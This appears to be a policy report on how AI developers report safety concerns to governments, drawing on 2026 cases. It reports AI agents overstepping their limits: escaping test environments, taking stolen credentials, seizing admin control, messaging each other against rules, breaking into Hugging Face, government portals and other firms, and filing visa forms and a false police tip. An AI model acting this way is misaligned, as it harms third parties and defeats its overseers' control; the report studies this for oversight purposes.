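# Reporting AI Safety Concerns to Governments: Voluntary Disclosure, Legal Duties and the Design of a Standard Process

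## What AI developers know that governments do not

Reporting AI safety concerns to governments means that companies that train AI models tell public authorities about dangers they have found in their own systems or in how those systems are used. It mainly concerns frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Each AI law defines this group by its own threshold of computing power, revenue or both. A report may describe a worrying test result, a break-in at the company, or an AI agent that has left the environment meant to contain it. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it run code, send messages and pursue a long task with little human supervision.

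On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directing agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The new term has the same scope as the existing statutory definition of AI, and agencies do not have to revise older regulations or contracts, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A federal document about "SI agents" therefore covers agents that exist today, although researchers have long used the term for a hypothetical machine that surpasses people in every domain, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains. The government's testing centre, part of the standards agency NIST, was also recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation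 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

### Why the knowledge sits with developers

Developers test a model before anyone else can, and they often remove the protections in the public version to measure its full capabilities. OpenAI did this in July 2026 to test hacking ability. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that the company switched off the filters that block high-risk cyber activity in its public products, and that the agents under test broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could see that an autonomous agent had attacked it. The public learned that the agents were OpenAI's five days later, when the company disclosed this.

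Developers use unreleased models for their own work as well as testing them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how the model used inside a company differs from the version customers get. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. The model may be able to read proprietary code, write experimental code and launch training runs, none of which a public chatbot can do on the company's servers. Employees with the right permissions can also rewrite its standing instructions. The stakes are higher too, because much of the work is AI research that shapes the next model. Anthropic has acknowledged that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites this disclosure as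 an example of how little detail such statements need to include.

In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* suggested that internal systems might run with fewer constraints, but called this intuition speculative. The evidence is now firmer. The OpenAI test is one documented case. CISA, the US agency that defends civilian federal networks, has also described the intended users of new federal guidance as organisations running "cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Outsiders still cannot say how far each company lowers its safeguards, or for how long.

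Regulators can learn about a released model without the company's help, through user complaints, independent researchers' tests, press coverage and scrutiny by rivals. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces none of these. They contrast this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it arrives, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial protocols and results to the regulator before and during testing. Public collections of AI failures do not fill the gap. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that the AI Incident Database, with more than 2,000 reports, covers tangible harms from deployed systems but does not track vulnerabilities, anticipated risks or near-misses.

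Developers also hold logs of what their agents did. To explain an agent's actions, an investigator needs the prompts it received, the tools it called, its written reasoning and the network traffic around it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that existing reporting processes do not gather enough of this material to make sense of agent incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, Arnold and Llerena listed what outsiders still could not establish, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what incentives the prompts created, how the models' safeguards differed from the public ones and how long the breach ran before anyone noticed. The answers are largely in OpenAI's records.

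Developers do not know everything about their own systems. Charnock and colleagues describe how a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a company that does not test its internal models systematically will tend to discover problems only after something fails. This limits any reporting system, because a company cannot report problems it has not found. A badly drafted duty to report can also discourage companies from looking. Arnold and Llerena warn that if the duty arises only from a risk assessment, and no rule sets a minimum standard for the assessment, the company has a reason to do a thin one or none.

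### Five kinds of reportable finding

Some of the most useful information for a government comes from tests in which nothing went wrong, so "incident" is too narrow a word for what it might need to know. The table lists five kinds of finding, with hypothetical examples.

| Kind of finding | What it is | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Test evidence that a model could help cause serious harm, before any harm has occurred | In a test before release, a model finds and exploits flaws in the control software of water plants without human help |
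| Control incident | An AI agent takes significant actions that break the limits set for it, though neither its operator nor an attacker told it to | An agent with orders to speed up a training job copies an administrator's password from a log and takes over another team's computers |
| Near-miss | An event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one | Engineers discover that a supposedly sealed test environment had a working route to the internet for two weeks, which no agent happened to use |
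| Security breach | Someone gains unauthorised access to the developer's systems; theft of model weights is the gravest case | An intruder uses a contractor's account to download the weights of an unreleased model |
| Serious misuse | A user turns a model to grave harm, or tries to | A paying customer has a model write and run the malware for an extortion campaign against hospitals |

Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and in effect they are the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Arnold and Llerena want governments to hear about model theft, and about any loss of control over a model, even when no harm has followed.

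Distinguishing between these kinds of event matters because different rules may apply to each. Whether an event is a control incident depends on who gave the instruction. If an attacker hides a command in a web page and an agent obeys it, which is called prompt injection, the federal agencies count the agent's action as instructed, so the event belongs with security breaches or misuse. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says that a computer system is the target in ordinary cybersecurity, whereas the AI system is the source in a control incident. If an agent escapes from its developer and breaks into another firm, the same event is a control incident for the developer and a cyberattack for the firm, and each may have to file its own report.

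A rule that requires developers to report only "incidents" will miss findings of dangerous capabilities. These findings involve no event or victim, only a judgement that a test score has implications outside the test. Kolt and colleagues therefore list evidence of dangerous capabilities (deception, cyber and biological capabilities, weapons development) as a separate category from incidents and near-misses.

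### Telling the government, the injured party and the public

A company that says it has "disclosed" an event may have told a government, told the people whose systems or data were harmed, or published an account. These serve different needs, and NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the voluntary federal guidance mentioned above, lists them as separate practices.

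An injured party needs facts it can act on within hours: which of its machines the agent reached, which passwords it took, and a timeline to compare with its own logs. The agencies count as injured parties even firms whose systems an agent only passed through on the way to its final target. A government needs some of the same facts, but also an explanation of why the agent acted as it did, because the next case may involve another company's model. The public needs enough to judge whether the developer took reasonable care. Informing one of these groups does not meet the needs of the others. A developer could brief officials within a day and leave the victim to work out the attack alone. In the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the federal guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed.

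The right amount of detail differs too. A full account of how an agent got past a monitor would help the next attacker, and figures on how much computing power a company gives its internal models would interest its rivals. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public high-level or redacted summaries, and giving regulators and trusted outside reviewers fuller material through secure channels. That seems sensible for most technical detail, but secrecy also limits outside scrutiny. Arnold and Llerena observe that many of the sharpest questions about the Hugging Face attack came from academics, rival companies' employees and online sceptics, who could ask them only because OpenAI had published a summary.

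### Event reports and access for testing

Governments also learn about models by testing them, which is different from receiving reports from developers. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), dated 2 June, directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for access to models. A developer can ask whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model", a status that depends on a classified assessment of its cyber capabilities. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners. The order states that this does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance. Such testing was already under way. Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* reported that CAISI said it had carried out about 40 evaluations,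 some of them on unreleased models.

Access lets officials reach their own conclusions instead of relying on a company's. Charnock and colleagues mention that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI non-public versions of their safety filters. The government testers found ways round the filters, and the companies used the results to strengthen them.

But this access is tied to a model's release, and safety incidents can happen at any time. A company may use a model internally for months before the 30-day window opens, or never release it. Officials who test a model's cyber capabilities during those 30 days will not learn from the tests that someone stole its weights months earlier, or that a customer is misusing an older model. Testing can at least partly replace a developer's reports of dangerous capabilities, but governments depend on someone telling them about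 the other four kinds of finding.

### What a standard process would fix in advance

Reporting is voluntary when the developer decides whether to report, what to include and when, even if it has publicly promised to report. It is compulsory when a law requires it and an authority can enforce that law. A mixed system compels reports of the gravest events and invites confidential voluntary reports of the rest. Proposals differ in how much they rely on each kind of reporting. Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, wants the law to require reports of incidents after deployment, a scope that could leave out much of what happens in internal testing. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, favour what they call a hybrid framework, which adds reports from citizens to the compulsory and voluntary ones. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms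 from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries to examine when each design choice suits AI.

Official language can blur these categories. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has called incident reporting a national security duty and not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which cites the news site Axios. The account specifies no way to check compliance and no penalty for failing to report. Such a statement pressures companies but does not make reporting compulsory in the sense used here.

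Whichever model a government chooses, a standard process settles six things in advance. The trigger is the condition that makes a report due. The clock is the time allowed and when it starts. The form lists what the report must contain. The recipient is a named body with a working channel. Protection covers the confidentiality of the report and the position of whoever makes it. Follow-up is what the recipient must do in response, starting with acknowledging the report.

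The trigger for reporting has to rest on facts that a developer can know early. Arnold and Llerena object to laws that require a company to establish that an agent was deceptive, or that catastrophic risk has risen, before it reports, because the report is supposed to start the inquiry that would settle those questions.

Warnings can fail to reach an agency when it is unclear who should receive them. In 2026 a security researcher found CISA's cloud keys in a public code repository. According to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026), nine notification emails went unanswered. The researcher tried the contractor, then a CISA platform meant for reporting other people's vulnerabilities, but the agency learned of the leak only when a journalist called. CISA conceded that its reporting channels "were not well defined".

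AI developers do not yet have a settled process for reporting safety concerns to governments. Charnock and colleagues found no standard procedure for reporting on internal models. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST still lists AI-specific reporting among the needs it plans to examine.

### What a government can do with a timely report

If a government learns before release about the hypothetical model that can break into water plants, it can warn the plants' operators, who have no other way of knowing, and press the makers of the vulnerable software to fix it. The June 2026 order provides for a clearinghouse with a similar role, run in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure, to validate software vulnerabilities and coordinate the distribution of patches. In cases of misuse or theft, the government can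 investigate. Police can seize servers and compel records, which a developer cannot, and the same order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

Other uses of these reports are slower. Kolt and colleagues suggest that a report of new cyber or biological capabilities could lead national security experts to propose further tests or new governance measures. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) argues for emergency protocols for AI systems that escape human control. Reports of near-misses would give planners real cases to work from.

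A report that stays in an agency without the expertise or authority to act on it takes up the developer's time and protects nobody. Arnold and Llerena see this danger in state laws that restrict the sharing of reports on internal use. A warning to a target loses most of its value within days, while evidence for a change in the rules stays useful for months. Arnold and Llerena therefore suggest sending a brief notice first when a full report would interfere with containing the damage, then a thorough account once the event is over or when officials ask for it.

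## How governments learned of AI incidents in 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed control incidents. Parnes, who co-founded a security company, counts roughly 30 accounts from the four companies in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing, and says about half of the incidents reached an outside party. He thinks the real number is probably over 80.

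Governments learned of these incidents in different ways. When an agent misused a government website, the developer contacted the agency that ran the site. After agents broke into private companies, the developers said in their first public accounts which companies they had contacted, but did not mention notifying a government.

The table shows separately how long a developer took to notice an event and how long it then took to tell the affected party. Where only the month is known, the table gives a range. Claude is Anthropic's family of models and Gemini is Google's.

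| Case | Event (2026 unless noted) | Developer noticed | Developer told affected party | Event to detection | Detection to notification | Developer told a government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | 8 days | 1 day | Unknown |
| OpenAI agent on the Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | 10 September | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 10 September |
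| Claude in three organisations' systems | April onwards | 24 July | 27 July; one organisation still out of reach on 30 July | 85–114 days for the earliest | 3 days | Unknown |
| Claude in a fourth organisation's system | January | August | Unknown | 6–8 months | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude's false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 9 days | 7 October |
| Claude's 20 visa applications | One in May; 19 in August, year disputed | Late September | 8 October | 4–5 months for the May application | About 1–2 weeks | 8 October |
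| Gemini in three companies' systems | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the company's own alert came on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. The alert concerned odd activity inside OpenAI's research network, and staff saw no link to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, and its own investigation had found the address of an OpenAI system. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of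 the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI discovered its role. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to a hacking test. On-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a piece of internal software. OpenAI took the software offline, told its supplier about the flaw on 6 July and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The incident response leaders did not yet understand that the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to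 act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

The 8 days in the table therefore start with the break-in. OpenAI had about eight weeks of evidence that its agents were getting past their limits, starting with the team's observation in late May. Its report records only one outside notice during those weeks, to the software supplier.

OpenAI's public accounts give no date for a notice to any government. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described working with Hugging Face and the supplier, and briefing its Safety and Security Committee. The August report's chapter on the response also mentions lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. OpenAI may have briefed officials privately, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that state law required it to report.

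According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their outside review therefore did not cover the warnings of May and June, or the days when OpenAI worked out what had happened and began telling people.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent under evaluation opened non-public statistics on a portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI says the agent reached no personal health records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company learned of the access in August, while reviewing past training after the Hugging Face attack. It emailed the Australian government at a publicly listed address on 10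 September.

Official documents tabled on 23 November give more of the dates. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had logged the event by 12 August. Nobody at the agency saw the email until 11 September, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Parnes gives the delay between breach and notice as 84 days, counting from the American date of the event, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email. Using Australian dates for both, the delay is 83 days.

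Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in late September and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. OpenAI then apologised publicly, as SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported on 29 September. The number of known sites had also grown by then. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* counts at least five federal and state websites, and the blog Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) refers to a company notice about a sixth.

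On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, testified before the Australian parliament's joint committee on AI. He said the company had waited to speak to those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thought it "better to inform even with partial information", and to use the right channels so that the information reaches several parts of a government. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Jo Briskey, who chairs the committee, called the episode "utterly unacceptable".

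Kwon's explanation that OpenAI wanted more facts could account for the delay of four weeks or more after the company logged the event, but not for the weeks before that, when it had not noticed the event. It also does not explain why OpenAI used a general inbox in September when it was able to send an executive to Sydney in October.

OpenAI told the committee that it would now notify affected parties immediately, send them regular updates and search its agents' tests back to November 2025. By the time of the hearing, it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents of this kind. The search, which costs more than US$500,000 a day, covers about 50 petabytes of data, so it may well turn up more old cases. OpenAI also said it would welcome compulsory reporting, which the Australian government is considering.

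### Anthropic's search of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases in which Claude broke into a real organisation's systems. In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. It published its findings on 30 July.

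Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environments. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company also said that the safeguards on its public models, which were absent in these tests, would have blocked the behaviour. In its post, Anthropic said it had notified Irregular, the three organisations and the operators of a public software registry that Claude had used, but it did not mention notifying a government.

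Two parts of this first account soon needed correcting. The search had missed a batch of records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, while compiling material for METR. SecurityWeek reported the company's disclosure of the fourth break-in.

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. In July it thought they were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a flaw in the model's own conduct. Its later assessment of all four cases found two recurring alignment problems: Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. An official who relied on the July account would have looked mainly at how companies set up their tests.

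The detection date also comes from Anthropic, and US Representative Casar has questioned it. In a follow-up letter, he asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular saw unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July, noting that Anthropic had not addressed the question when he first asked it on 10 August. If anyone did see such activity, the three-month delay in detection was partly a failure to act.

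### The visa applications and the false murder tip

Anthropic then widened its search from hacking tests to tests in which it had deliberately given Claude internet access. It found less severe cases in late September and published a report on them on 9 October. In *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Ghaffary writes that these included exploiting basic software flaws, submitting forms and bypassing restrictions on public data. Some cases involved federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic did not name the affected bodies because some had asked it not to.

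One government body, the State Department, received 20 visa applications from Claude. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the live website and submitted the form there. A department spokesman said that all the applications were incomplete and that staff had processed none, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

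The sources disagree about when the visa applications were filed. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, cites a State Department official for 19 applications "in August and one in May" but gives no year. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the 19 to August 2025 and the other to May 2026. PJ Media is a partisan commentary site, but its dating would explain why the official mentioned August first. If that dating is right, the 19 applications went unnoticed for about 13 months; if they were filed in August 2026, they went unnoticed for two months at most.

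In the Philadelphia case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through a test on 18 July in which it invented example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. On a police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, it wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description" in the area. It left the name and contact fields blank, and the site's spam filter caught the message. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the instructions barred Claude from creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not expressly bar submitting forms. Anthropic said the model appeared to have been producing sample content and not trying to mislead anyone.

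Police found the tip in the site's records only after Anthropic told them about it on 7 October, according to Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*. Company representatives met police officials the next day. In a statement reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to*, the department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. It also demanded stronger safeguards against such incidents affecting city systems without the city's knowledge. The police published their statement on the morning of 9 October, and Anthropic referred to it in its report that day.

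Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police on Wednesday 7 October, the State Department on Thursday and the White House's Super Intelligence Force on Friday, the day it published. The company said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The task force called them "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government systems and demanded immediate disclosure from the whole industry.

OpenAI's agents had also made unintended contact with US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. According to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, an outside research lab, Transluce, also recorded a crude, unsuccessful attack on the Education Department's website by agents presumably linked to OpenAI.

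### Google's tests and the misuse of Claude

Much less is public about Google's case. Parnes writes that Gemini breached three companies in May and that Google took roughly four months to confirm the breaches, which puts the confirmation in September. He does not say when Google noticed them, or when it told the companies or any government. Google could have known for most of those four months or for only a few days before confirming the breaches.

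Companies handle serious misuse differently, because the threat comes from a customer whom the police or intelligence services may want to pursue. In September, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) described hacking operations that the company had disrupted over the previous six months, run by users including suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money and politically motivated individuals. The company said it had blocked the activity and shared information with "government authorities and industry partners", according to the Associated Press (2026). That statement doesn't include the agencies' names or the dates, so it can't be used to calculate how long the company took to tell them.

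### Where the time went

Hoefer uses the Philadelphia case to distinguish when an event happens from when it is detected and when it is reported. In the cases with usable dates, most of the delay came before detection. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false tip and 9 to report it, so the delay the police complained about was mainly a failure to notice. Anthropic sent notices to the three organisations in its July disclosure within 3 days of discovery, though on 30 July it was still trying to reach one of them. The earliest break-in was already about three months old.

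OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents within a day or so of the first alert, but in the Medicare case it took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia. Hugging Face had already announced an attack and was looking for the culprit, while Services Australia had noticed nothing. A developer is under less pressure to report quickly when nobody else knows about the event. That may explain the difference, but two cases are too few to prove it, and the Hugging Face attack was also much more serious.

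Hugging Face was unusual in detecting the intrusion on its own. Services Australia, the Philadelphia police and the two organisations Anthropic reached depended on the developer to tell them.

The content of the notices also varied. OpenAI gave Hugging Face specific credentials, which the two companies could match against their separate investigations. The Philadelphia police received the dates, a description of the test and an account of what Anthropic had changed since. The Super Intelligence Force received details of the incidents and an assurance that the activity had stopped, but had no evident way to check that assurance that day.

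When notice comes late, the evidence needed to check a developer's account can also be lost. Parnes points out that organisations typically keep their system logs for 90 days. The Medicare notice arrived after 83 days and the Philadelphia one after 81, so with 90-day retention the agencies would have had seven and nine days to save their records. An organisation that Claude entered in January would have lost its logs from that month by the time Anthropic found the case in August.

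## What developers have agreed to report voluntarily

Developers and governments had set up several voluntary channels before the incidents of 2026 became known, and the US government added two more that autumn. Some commitments are in the companies' own safety policies. Others are agreements between companies or give government testers access to models. Breaking these commitments carries no penalty in itself, but California can penalise a large developer under its frontier AI law for breaking its own published framework.

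### Company safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what precautions it will take if a model has them. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what the leading companies had promised to report. It found no information on any procedure at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI for reporting serious incidents. It found commitments to tell a government when a model crosses a danger threshold at only two of the five, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

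Anthropic promised to "notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). The AI Safety Levels were the sets of precautions that Anthropic required at successive levels of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. This trigger was easy to apply because Anthropic decided which level a model needed, and it could prompt a notice before any harm occurred. But it covered only findings of dangerous capabilities, not an agent's escape or a theft of model weights. It would also become less useful over time, because officials would learn little from another notice once all of a company's main models needed more than ASL-2.

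Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, which it calls "the voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks from AI systems" (Anthropic, 2026). The version in force since 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), centres on a safety roadmap and a series of Risk Reports, with procedures for publication, redaction and external review. The notes on ASLs are now in an appendix, and no heading covers notifying governments. Anyone relying on the 2025 promise would need to check that its wording is still in the new text. Officials can read the published part of a Risk Report, but publication does not alert a particular agency that it needs to act.

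Google DeepMind's promise has more conditions. Under version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company must conclude that a model has reached a "critical capability level", its term for a threshold of dangerous ability, and that the model poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". It will then "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" where this would make frontier AI safer. The previous version also included this commitment.

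This clause covers only "unmitigated" risks. Suppose Google's tests show that a model can break into the control software of water plants, but filters in the public version block such requests. If Google considers the filters good enough, the clause gives it no reason to tell anyone. Officials might still want to check the filters themselves, or ask which employees can use the model without them.

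When the Institute asked about incident response, OpenAI described its internal arrangements, including thresholds for escalating a problem, staff on call and the ability to withdraw a model version worldwide. It had withdrawn a version of GPT-4o, one of its chatbot models, after an update made the model too flattering. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, described something closer to a channel for reporting to government, with a 24-hour communication protocol and contacts at relevant agencies for each area of risk. Although this is the company's own account, it suggests that a developer can set up such a channel before an emergency.

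In October 2026, OpenAI promised to notify affected parties immediately. This helps a government when an agent has reached a government system, but it does not oblige OpenAI to tell officials about an incident at a private company or one that OpenAI contains on its own network.

Developers also publish reports on the misuse of their models. The Future of Life Institute lists eight from OpenAI between February 2024 and October 2025, two from Anthropic in 2025 and one from Google in January 2025. OpenAI's reports name hostile groups, describe their methods and give the number of accounts the company has closed. The reports are useful to investigators, but OpenAI chooses which cases to include and when to publish.

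### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about risks to national security and public safety, such as help with weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks. According to the Future of Life Institute, the agreement covers three categories:

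- flaws that someone could exploit to defeat a model's safety or security measures
- threats involving unauthorised access to a model or manipulation of it
- capabilities that could harm society on a large scale

These categories cover dangerous-capability findings, security breaches and some misuse, but there is no separate category for control incidents. If an agent escaped through a flaw in a test environment, a member could share the flaw under the first category. It is less clear which category would cover an explanation of why the agent tried to escape, although other developers would want to know that before training similar models.

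The information goes to other companies. The Institute lists the agreement as industry sharing, separately from commitments to notify governments, and mentions no role for officials. A warned company might choose to pass information on to an agency.

The Institute also found the details of implementation and use unclear, so outsiders cannot judge how often or how quickly members share information, or what happens to a member that withholds it. The Institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shares incident data with other companies.

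### Testing agreements in the United States and Britain

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, works under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, when the centre was called the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements provide for access to major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's technology department, not a regulator, and also depends on developers' consent. Neither body can fine a company for refusing access, but the company loses the testers' findings and the credibility of outside testing.

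Under these arrangements, the developer supplies a model and officials produce findings about it. Developers have a practical reason to take part because they get expert work in return, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when the two institutes tested their safety filters.

There is no public sign that the agreements led developers to tell the institutes about control incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with both institutes before July 2026, but neither company mentioned informing them in its first account of that month's disclosures. Unless the companies did so privately, regular contact with government testers was not enough to prompt a report.

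In November 2025 the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) called the status quo insufficient because technical expertise remained concentrated in a handful of companies while the government was "playing catch-up". Testing gives officials some of that expertise, as well as contacts at the companies whom they could call in an emergency. Those contacts would help any reporting process, even if the agreements require no reports.

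### The June order and the White House Accord

The executive order of 2 June 2026 added a voluntary 30-day window in which officials can test a covered frontier model before its release. A developer can still release its model if it never asks whether the model is covered or if it declines to give officials access.

A bill before Congress would require more, MeriTalk reports. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make developers give the NSA access to covered models before their first release and before deployment after a substantial modification. Developers would also have to share information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could extend this by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment,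 but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing cannot replace national security oversight, and that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to do the government's job. His bill would give officials the developer's own test results, which would help when those tests find dangerous capabilities. But like the June order, it ties review to deployment, so an agent's escape during training would not trigger a review. Officials might first learn of the escape months later, from the developer's submission.

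On 29 September the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company is to have internal controls, including some to prevent its models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes faults. An independent external auditor assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from the team and the auditor.

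The law firm's summary of the Accord does not mention reporting to a government. If an AI agent breaks into another company, the information goes no further than the developer's own directors. Less than two weeks after the Accord, the Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure from the whole industry, which the four layers do not include.

The signatories also agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards", and they could use those meetings to settle a common form or deadline for reports. Such meetings carry a legal risk, as Crowell & Moring point out that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. The Accord suggests only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law.

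### The federal key practices of October 2026

The guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 comes closest to a reporting process for control incidents. It contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Practices 8 to 10 cover notifying affected parties, the government and the public.

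The agencies define a control incident broadly. The limit the agent breaks can be explicit or implicit, and the incident need not affect anyone outside the company. The agencies also include incidents that do not involve hacking, such as unauthorised payments and the unauthorised operation of physical machinery.

The definition is fairly broad when applied to the cases of 2026. Claude's instructions did not expressly forbid it to submit forms, but a false tip to the Philadelphia police could still break an implicit limit. It is less clear whether a message that a spam filter caught was "significant". OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had taken administrator control of internal software, which would fit the definition even if no outside organisation had been involved.

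The guidance supports the broader reading, but the press release from NSA (2026) suggests a narrower one. The release describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". A company that read only the release might conclude that it need not report an escape it contained on its own network.

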